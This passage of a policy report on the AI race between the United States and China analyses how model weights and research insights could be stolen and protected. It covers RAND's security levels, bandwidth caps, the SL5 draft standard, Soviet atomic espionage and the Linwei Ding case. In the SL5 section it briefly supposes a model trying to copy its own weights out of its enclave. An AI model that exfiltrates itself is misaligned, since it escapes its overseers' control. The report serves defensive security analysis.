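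American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake about missiles, overestimating the Soviet force. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, they estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961, with photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number may have been as low as four, and the United States was well ahead.

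The large figures were based on what Soviet factories could produce rather than what they had produced. Soviet leaders had decided not to build many of their first, clumsy missile, but Nikita Khrushchev boasted as if they had built many. The American armed services also disagreed about the numbers, and the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, gave the highest estimates.

Both errors have counterparts in AI. An analyst who predicts the timing of a rival's progress from its shortage of chips reasons as the CIA did about uranium, and may be badly wrong if the rival has found or stolen a better method. Treating China's total stock of chips as the size of a hidden project repeats the missile-gap mistake, because that total is only an upper limit. DeepSeek's case loosely resembles 1949, in that Americans expected scarcity to hold a rival back more than it did. But DeepSeek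 was a private company that published its work, and no public record shows what date, if any, the agencies had predicted.

The three cases can't show which way intelligence services usually err. People remember them because somebody was badly wrong, and nobody has made a comparable list of estimates that turned out to be accurate.

Fallout revealed the Soviet bomb, and photographs showed that the supposed missile gap did not exist. But training a model produces no fallout, and a photograph of a data centre doesn't show how good the model inside is. Washington learned how capable R1 was because DeepSeek chose to publish it.

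### Models that nobody outside has seen

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, to test them, write code or help with research. The public gap between two countries therefore depends partly on how long each side waits. Suppose that Chinese models come out seven months after equally capable American ones, which was the average Epoch AI reported. If American companies hold their models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, the real gap is ten months (7 + 4 − 1). If the delays are reversed, it is four months. An analyst who knows only that each side waits between zero and six months can conclude only that the real gap is between one and thirteen months.

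These delays are invented, but analysts do face this uncertainty. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec writes in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that outsiders have "limited visibility" into the models China does not release, so the gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. A Chinese analyst studying San Francisco has the same problem. The calculation also assumes that every model is eventually released, but a covert project might never release its models.

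Each government can see more of its own companies' work than its rival can. China requires AI services for the public to pass a security review and register before launch. The United States has a voluntary review of frontier models before release, under Executive Order 14409. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reports complaints from five Democratic senators that the review's standards are opaque. Neither arrangement would necessarily cover a model that a company never meant to release. A government could therefore misjudge its own country's position as well as its rival's, and either mistake could distort its estimate of the lead.

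Unreleased models matter most if they speed up AI research. A laboratory could then pull further ahead for months while its public products barely changed. CNAS also warns that the arrival of AGI might not be a distinct or observable event. An intelligence service waiting for an equivalent of the 1949 Soviet nuclear test might wait for something that never happens, while the capability gradually came into use.

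### What each kind of error costs

A government that overestimates its rival will tend to skip safety tests, spend heavily on a crash programme or consider attacking a project that poses little threat. It may also start the race it fears. After the missile-gap scare, the United States built around a thousand Minuteman missiles, and many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because the Soviet Union was so far behind. Chinese leaders who saw Washington rush into a secret AGI project, in the mistaken belief that China already had one, would have good reason to start their own.

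A government that underestimates its rival is more likely to leave its laboratories poorly guarded, put off negotiations and expect to have more time for safety work than it does. When it discovers its mistake, it may overreact. Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead about five months after the first Soviet atomic test, over the objections of the government's scientific advisers.

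Analysts can reduce the damage from a wrong estimate by giving a range instead of a single date or number, and by saying which observation would change their minds. Political leaders then have to choose policies that are tolerable at both ends of the range. Better protection for model weights is worth having whether the rival is two months behind or twenty. Dropping a safety test to save a month makes sense, if ever, only when the rival is close, and the evidence on unreleased models can't establish that.

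## Stealing model weights and protecting them

A model works only while its weights are loaded into running chips, so a developer can't lock the weights away. RAND (2024) lists five settings in which developers use weights: training, research on the trained model, the company's own internal work, services sold over the internet, and installations at a customer's site. Each setting needs at least one copy, and a popular service needs many. The developer has to protect every copy, because a thief who steals any one of them gets the product of all the compute, data and research that went into the model.

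RAND considers weights easier to protect than many of an AI company's other secrets. Nobody can memorise a frontier model's weights as they could an idea, and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. Most staff can use the model through software that runs it without giving them access to the weights.

### Why developers limit outbound traffic

The size of the file also helps the developer. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, if each number needs one byte. Copying the whole file out would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

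Developers cap outbound traffic so that copying the weights takes longer. A cap of 1 megabit per second gives security staff three months to notice a theft instead of a quarter of an hour. It barely affects people who only want text from the model, since it still allows about 20,000 words a second. Anthropic lists outbound bandwidth limits and two-person authorisation among its protections for weights.

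A cap is less useful on a busy public service. Suppose the service sends answers to 100,000 customers at once, at ten words a second each. That text adds up to about 48 megabits per second, and at that speed a thief could copy out a terabyte in less than two days. The developer can't set the cap below its customers' traffic, so it also has to check that the outgoing data consists of answers.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different machines in mind. A research cluster can operate under a much lower cap than a service with millions of users.

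### How attackers could reach the weights

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems of some kind.

| Category | Vectors | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Software flaws, including some that the software's makers don't know about |
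| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Stolen passwords, or staff tricked into giving access |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | Weak encryption or a deliberate back door |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | A less secure extra copy, or a badly configured system |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, or distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, or signals that leak from equipment |
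| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised suppliers, equipment or code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, or a spy who applies for a job |

The specialists then scored how feasible each attack vector was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. According to RAND, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and using an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while a top state would have more than an 80 per cent chance. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for states.

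These figures estimate the chance that one operation against an average technology company would bring the attacker closer to the weights, not the chance that it would steal them. A complete theft may need several such successes, but a state can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 67 per cent.

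A strong defence against one category of attack doesn't make up for a weak defence against another. A developer that has fixed every software flaw can still lose the weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten copy. RAND's specialists largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their views varied widely on physical intrusion, leaking signals and human spies. Estimates are therefore least certain for the methods that distinguish a rival state from a criminal gang.

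### The five security levels

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
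| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Few and central copies, copy-resistant software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, protection of weights during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, eight layers |

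The difference between SL4 and SL5 is how badly a state wants a particular model. The leading agencies can carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but they reserve their best people and methods for a handful of targets. A model that seemed likely to decide the rivalry between the United States and China would presumably be one of those targets.

Moving from SL3 to SL4 requires a change of approach as well as more spending. At SL4, a developer no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware to protect the most critical points, so it builds those protections into specialised hardware. It also adopts confidential computing, in which data stays encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. RAND's specialists strongly supported this technology, but it was not ready for production use in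 mid-2024.

RAND describes systems at the first four levels as "likely" to stop the relevant attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that some of the necessary measures might take five years. Some of its specialists thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. The levels are guidelines, and a company that implements every listed measure may still be vulnerable.

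### What SL5 would require

RAND's list has since become the starting point for a more detailed standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of it, written on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. The Task Force's 100-person technical group includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. The standard is meant to withstand an attack equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion.

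The draft groups its controls into ten families, taken from a catalogue that American government agencies already use. Four of the families deal mainly with who and what gets near the model: access control, user and device identification, personnel security, and physical protection. The other six cover software configuration, programme management, system purchases, supply chains, communications, and the integrity of systems and data.

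The group mainly has in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own research. Most frontier developers now earn money by connecting their models to the internet. Once a model is worth more as a researcher inside the company than as a product, the company can give up that revenue and disconnect it. Under the draft, the company would then run the model on a network with no outside connections. Sealed-off areas of that network, called Weight Enclaves, would hold the most valuable models. They would have physical limits on outbound traffic and run only code that staff had tested and cryptographically signed. These barriers would also help if the model tried to copy its own weights elsewhere.

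The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This first draft concentrates on measures that a company can't add in a hurry:

- **Buildings.** The enclaves need rooms like those in which American officials handle top-secret intelligence, with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety rules require them, and shielding against leaking radio signals. It is much easier to design a data centre this way than to rebuild one full of working machines.
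- **Hardware.** Chips need built-in protection even against someone who controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's central processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs don't cover physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a laboratory has to ask for them while the manufacturer is still planning the chip.
- **Staff.** At least two thoroughly vetted people must be present whenever anyone is in the protected area. A company can't recruit and check that many people at short notice, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private employer can vet them well enough without government help.

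The target may be too late for the group's intended use. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI succeeds early that year and SL5 is ready only at the end of 2029, the company would use a model for almost two years without the protection it needs.

SL5 would also make a covert project harder to hide. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and any transfer too large for the traffic limit must travel on encrypted disks. That could rule out Scher and Thiergart's method of avoiding detection by training one model across many small sites. A state that follows the SL5 draft would probably have to put all its chips in one large building, which would be easier to find by satellite.

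It is also uncertain whether encryption can protect long connections between sites. The draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that one flaw doesn't expose the traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this would stop the most capable states. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other agencies said the risk was not immediate or widespread. Spies already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Weights are less vulnerable to this than diplomatic cables, because a frontier model may be ordinary by the time anyone can decrypt a recording of its transfer.

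### How well the laboratories are protected

The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters said it could not verify the report, in a story carried by Daily Sabah. Anthropic responded that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The company added that it limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers. An assessor without access can miss both secret protections and faults in the ones a company advertises, so the rating could be too low or too high.

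Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security. Rosen said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they need against a state like China. Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic* reports that OpenAI said protecting its models was a top priority and that it used several layers of defence, including AI, both of which could be true of a company at SL3.

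The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop these more capable attackers. This admission is more persuasive than a rating from anonymous sources because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below, but the difference would matter little to a state planning a theft.

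Anthropic's ten listed controls include the traffic limits and two-person approval, as well as hardware security keys, a list of permitted programs, restrictions on where staff can store weights, and hourly identity checks for people with special privileges. RAND puts hardware keys at SL2, approval by several people at SL3 and strict lists of permitted programs at SL4, so the controls don't match a single level. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version and didn't say which six.

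Anthropic's policy covers some attacks by states. *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage that includes state programmes using "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" but leaves out insiders working for a state. The post argues that Anthropic probably doesn't meet even this standard. The limit to non-targeted techniques matters because a state that wanted one company's best model would have little reason to rely on them.

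Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. Its models run in more and more data centres, and some operators are better at security than others. It also thinks stealing weights becomes more tempting as developers restrict the easier alternatives by checking customers more carefully and making distillation more difficult.

The Financial Times ratings cover two American companies, so they can't show whether China guards its models better. Developers of Chinese open-weight models have no reason to guard weights that anyone can download. But unreleased Chinese models, including any in a covert project, need the same protection from American spies as American models need from Chinese ones.

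### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, and none of the best-known scares of 2026 was a confirmed theft either. Newmoney's *Financial Times* points out that the SL3 rating is a judgement about how well the companies could resist an attack, not a finding that anyone has taken a model.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, and that for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors could use the model but didn't get its weights. Anthropic closed the route within hours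 of the tip.

RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after the company shared it with selected researchers. A model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024 through an employee of one of its customers. Both leaks came through people who were allowed to have the files, so neither involved a state breaking in.

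The lack of a confirmed theft since then is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief can run a stolen model in private. Most intrusions by the most sophisticated hacking groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew about had never become public. A company that finds a theft may keep it secret to avoid alarming its investors, and a government may do so to avoid alerting the thief.

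The most valuable models are also too new for any theft of them to have become public. If a state copied a model in mid-2026 and the victim took two years to discover it, the public would not learn of the theft before mid-2028. By then the model would be far behind the frontier, but the state could have used it while it was still valuable.

Some evidence suggests that theft is not widespread. American agencies accuse several Chinese companies of distilling American models, which the companies would have much less reason to do if they had the models' weights. This suggests that those companies don't have the newest American weights. It is much weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model to themselves because a sudden improvement in a commercial product could reveal the theft. American agencies that had stolen an unreleased Chinese model would have the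 same reason to keep it secret.

### What protection costs in research speed

RAND's specialists disagreed most about measures that would slow people down. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was limited to a number of people in the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. The SL5 draft would also stop researchers from writing and running code interactively inside a Weight Enclave. Researchers used to changing a line and rerunning the code immediately would first have to get the new version tested and signed.

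Good design can reduce these drawbacks. Thiergart and colleagues propose letting people and AI systems run quick experiments on restricted machines that are on the isolated network but have no direct access to the most valuable weights. RAND recommends developing devices for AI like the sealed hardware that already protects cryptographic keys, which can use a key without ever releasing it. Such a device would let many people use a model that none of them could copy. *AI Security Priorities* also proposes this kind of protection for places where existing secure processors aren't good enough, such as highly sensitive national security sites.

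Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the chance of theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory seven months ahead of its foreign rival adopts rules that slow its research by a fifth. After a year it has made 9.6 months of progress instead of 12, a loss of 2.4 months. A theft might erase the whole seven-month lead. If months of lead were all that mattered, the rules would be worthwhile only if they cut that year's chance of theft by more than about 34 percentage points (2.4 ÷ 7). If they slowed research by only 5 per cent, a cut of about 9 points would be enough.

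The calculation is crude. It leaves out the harm a stolen model could do in other hands, which is a reason to accept a larger slowdown. But it also assumes that theft wipes out the whole lead, although a thief with only the weights would still lack many of the methods needed to build the next model. Nobody has good figures for the chance of theft, which is partly why security staff and researchers in the same company can disagree in good faith about what to do.

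Companies also have less incentive than their country does to protect model weights, because a laboratory that slows down to do so may lose customers to a domestic competitor that doesn't. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A rule for all American laboratories would remove the disadvantage at home but would still slow them down relative to China.

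Under the Task Force's plan, a laboratory could prepare its buildings and chips now and put off the working rules that would slow it down. Knowing when to adopt those rules is difficult. The six months needed to put the protections in place is almost as long as America's average lead, so a laboratory that waits until it has trained a model worth a top-priority operation to steal could lose the model before it is protected.

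### Whether government custody would help

The security argument for a government project, which Leopold Aschenbrenner made, assumes that the state would guard the weights better than companies do.

On the same day as the Financial Times report, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into computer systems at several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that China opposes and cracks down on hacking, and objected to using cybersecurity to smear the country. The FBI declined to comment.

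Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that the hackers are suspected of using Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer to help organisations defend themselves. It tries known flaws that a system's owner hasn't yet fixed. RAND puts regular software updates in SL1, its lowest security level, so if the reports are accurate, some government networks were failing at basic maintenance.

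The breaches don't show that the government would protect model weights less well than the companies would. Their extent is unclear, and the CIA doesn't necessarily keep its most important secrets on every network it uses. Officials would presumably keep a frontier model on an isolated network that an outsider could not reach with a tool like Artex.

RAND notes that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, and cites press reports from 2017 that the NSA had lost secrets and the CIA had lost hacking tools. Those tools were files, as model weights are, and both agencies had the guards, security clearances and criminal penalties that supporters of government custody want.

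Government custody might also add a copy of the weights instead of replacing the existing ones. If Anthropic gave the government a model and kept selling access to it, a thief could target either the company or the government. The government would have to take the model off the market to get the full security benefit, and the company would lose the revenue that pays for its next model.

Governments can help without taking the weights. RAND expects that developers will probably need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5, and Rosen wants developers to have access to classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend American civilian networks, has lost many staff to job cuts and has had no Senate-confirmed head for nearly two years.

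A Chinese state project would also face American spies. Donald Trump responded to the reported breaches by saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us", and added that he thought the United States did it better. If he is right, Beijing has even less reason to assume that a model is safe because the state holds it.

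## Stealing research ideas and recruiting insiders

Even if a laboratory guarded its weights perfectly, a rival could still steal the knowledge used to make them. Copying a terabyte of weights can take months on a throttled connection, but a page describing a new training method could be sent in a fraction of a second, or an employee could simply remember it.

In a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights (the know-how for building better models) into three groups. Some improve a model before or during its main training. Others improve the model after that training, often cheaply. The rest make a finished model run faster or give better answers.

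How hard an insight is to guard depends on its size, how many staff need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal, but a tuning trick may fit into a few sentences. Even the central idea of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is short enough to give away in a casual conversation. Securing the code for a method doesn't protect the same method in documents and in its inventors' memories.

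### RAND's levels for research secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took the 38 attack vectors in RAND's study of model weights and added six that matter mainly for stealing ideas. These include drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and approaching former employees. The 20 specialists they consulted thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

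The study then defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for protection against the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. A developer first needs suitable protection for its weights, then adds the insight measures on top. The two levels can differ, for example SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Who may know what | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
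| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of important devices | No new limits | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Encrypted disks, security training, exit procedures for departing staff | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels, limits on copying and screenshots, monitoring for odd behaviour, no personal devices | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people | Noticeable |
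| ISL4 | Isolated networks, soundproof rooms, strict travel rules, duty to report relationships | Encryption separates the compartments | Reshapes the organisation |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site | Nobody works in two of the top compartments | Security comes before convenience, even in an emergency |

Compartments matter most in this scheme. If each researcher knows only part of the work, a spy who gets hired can give away only that part. ISL4 also includes "canary traps", in which security staff plant false information so they can trace a leak to its source. But ISL5 would make it particularly hard to combine ideas from different areas, which is often how AI researchers make progress.

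Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels, though this is an informed guess not based on an inspection. They think an ordinary company can achieve ISL3, since defence contractors already work under similar rules, but that developers might need government help to reach ISL4 or ISL5. Their specialists disagreed about soundproofing and shielded rooms. Those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

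### What a stolen method is worth

Suppose a leading laboratory has 100,000 chips and its foreign rival has 50,000. With the usual methods, a new model takes the leader three months to train and the rival six. The leader then discovers a method that halves the compute required and uses it to train the first of three models. The table shows when each side would finish the three models, in months from that point, if the rival steals nothing, the first model's weights, or the method.

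| Model | Leader | Rival, no theft | Rival, stolen weights | Rival, stolen method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 1.5 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 3 | 18 | 12 | 9 |

The rival gets the first model sooner if it steals the weights than if it steals the method, but it gets the third model later. It does not catch the leader either way, because the leader also has the method and has twice as many chips. Stealing the method does let the rival train a model as quickly as the leader could before the discovery.

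The example assumes that all three models need the same compute, that only training takes time, and that the weights reveal nothing about the method. It also assumes that the rival's engineers can use the method immediately. If they needed two months to get it working, they would finish the three models in months 5, 8 and 11. The rival would still have the third model sooner than if it had stolen the weights, but only by a month.

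A rival also gains less from stealing a method it would soon have discovered itself. If it would have discovered the method after eight months, it could steal only the weights and still finish the third model in month 10. Stealing the method would then save it one month instead of three.

With the stolen method, a thief with 1,000 chips would need 12.5 years instead of 25 to train the first model. The thief would do better to sell the method to someone with more chips. A leaked insight is therefore most dangerous when it reaches a state close behind the leader.

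### What Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union had a description of the plutonium bomb before the United States had tested one, even though the Manhattan Project hid its work from the American public and most of Congress. Supporters of a secret government AI project often cite the Manhattan Project's security.

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941, while working on the British bomb project. The British sent him to the United States at the end of 1943, and he reached Los Alamos the following August. American officials relied on the British to vet him.

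At Los Alamos, Fuchs worked on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. In June 1945 he met a courier, Harry Gold, in Santa Fe and gave him a written description of the bomb, with a sketch and the main dimensions. He knew so much partly because J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had insisted that its scientists discuss their work with one another. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, would have preferred tighter limits on what each scientist knew.

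Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos in 1944. That autumn, on leave in New York, he offered his services to the Soviet Union because he thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. He passed on information about implosion. He and Fuchs did not know about each other, so Soviet officials could compare two independent accounts.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, read the spies' reports and used them to decide what his colleagues should work on, usually without telling them where the ideas came from. Soviet physicists checked the calculations and experiments themselves. By 1949 they had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but the programme's leaders wanted the safest route to a successful test, so they built a close copy of the American bomb first and did not test their own design until 1951.

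In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months in building an atomic bomb. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is a standard history of the Soviet programme, put it at one to two years, and others have argued for more or less. In Russia in the 1990s, former intelligence officers and bomb physicists, each with an obvious interest in the answer, quarrelled publicly over who deserved the credit.

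The estimates also differ because nobody knows what would have happened without the spies. A bomb design is of little use without plutonium, and the Soviet Union was short of the uranium from which reactors make it. If Soviet scientists could have completed their own design while they waited for plutonium, the stolen one saved little time. But spies also reported which ways of producing the material were promising, and these reports could have saved time on the slowest part of the work. The United States published some of this information itself in August 1945 in the Smyth Report, its official account of the project, so historians have to decide how much the spies added to what was already public.

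A stolen AI method that reduces compute needs would be worth more than a stolen bomb design, because it would directly ease a shortage of chips.

The Manhattan Project was a single wartime programme that hired quickly while the Soviet Union was an ally, so it can't show how often secret projects fail. Still, it shows that a determined insider can get past military control and go undetected for years. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had decrypted Soviet messages that pointed to him. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, and he served nine. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but the government never charged him, partly because using the decrypted messages in court would have revealed that it could read them. The evidence against him became public in the 1990s.

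### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for use in China was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another, Zhisuan.

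Ding took information about Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Only some of this fits RAND's definition of algorithmic insights, and none of it included model weights. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) describes how the engineer pasted text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge so that he would appear to be in the office. Google found out in late 2023, about a year and a half after the first uploads, when it learned that he had pitched his company to investors at a public event in China.

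Ding's lawyers argued that the documents couldn't be trade secrets because thousands of employees had access to them, and one lawyer said that Google "chose openness over security". The jury rejected the argument, but such wide access was a real weakness. RAND's ISL2 would have limited who could open the files, and ISL3 includes controls on copying text and monitoring for unusual behaviour. A background check when Google hired Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since he began copying files three years later.

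In January 2026 the jury convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft counts, as Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported.

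The decision depended partly on timing. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". But he applied in late 2023, months after the last upload. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

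On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient, and that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

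In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related companies. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry says the country's AI achievements have "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports.

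So far, the case has established that an employee stole secrets to start a business in China, but not that the Chinese state directed him or received anything. Less is public about other prosecutions. The National Law Review mentions cases around the United States that aim to protect AI technology, but that description could equally cover chip smuggling.

The Justice Department's new Super Intelligence Task Force may bring more cases. It includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, and will recommend which offences prosecutors should focus on. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that prosecutors must tell the task force, if it asks, when they open an AI investigation and before they file charges or settle. They can skip this step in an emergency.

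The memo of 13 October that created the task force refers to safeguarding American leadership in AI "against compromise" and to misuse by foreign states. The National Law Review's summary of the task force's six duties doesn't mention stolen trade secrets specifically, though the duty to organise criminal enforcement is broad enough to include them. Prosecution can punish a thief and perhaps deter others, but it doesn't get a secret back. Ding was sentenced more than four years after his first upload.

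### Are there spies in the laboratories now?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone.

Coxon's 90 per cent is a personal estimate that he gave under questioning, and the article reports no name, incident or document to support it. Coxon says the companies hire quickly from around the world and do little vetting, unlike defence contractors such as SpaceXAI. He has seen how two of the companies recruit, so his account of the opportunity for spying deserves some weight. But a researcher wouldn't normally know about a counterintelligence investigation, and one who did probably couldn't discuss it on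 a podcast.

Coxon's estimate is not absurd. If a laboratory has 5,000 employees and each independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of working for Chinese intelligence, the chance that at least one does is about 92 per cent. The headcount and the individual risk are both invented, and halving the individual risk would cut the result to about 71 per cent. Nobody outside the intelligence services has good evidence about the individual risk, so outsiders cannot confirm or refute Coxon's figure by calculation.

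A spy on the staff also may not be able to steal much. Most employees can't copy a model's weights, despite Coxon's warning that insiders could take models at any time. A spy in the sales department may never hear about an unpublished training method. A rival is therefore more likely to have a spy inside a laboratory than to have one who can steal something useful.

The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reported in November that American intelligence agencies had accused China of mobilising officials, private companies and ordinary citizens to obtain AI and chip technology through hacking and "honey traps", in which an agent seduces a target. These accusations concern attempts and aren't evidence that China succeeded at any particular company. But the lack of a publicly exposed spy isn't reassuring, since the government knew about Hall for more than 40 years before the public did.

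### Vetting people without losing them

Coxon wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring limits like those in aerospace. Checks could find hidden debts, false CVs and undisclosed employers. But Tschirhart and Stockton note that a standard government check can take months or even years, and clearing the field's many Chinese researchers could be harder still.

A laboratory can reduce the delay by vetting only the people who handle its most sensitive assets. This works for weights, which few staff need to read directly, but less well for insights, because the researchers developing a new method have to know it. The laboratory has to vet nearly all its researchers unless it also splits their work into compartments.

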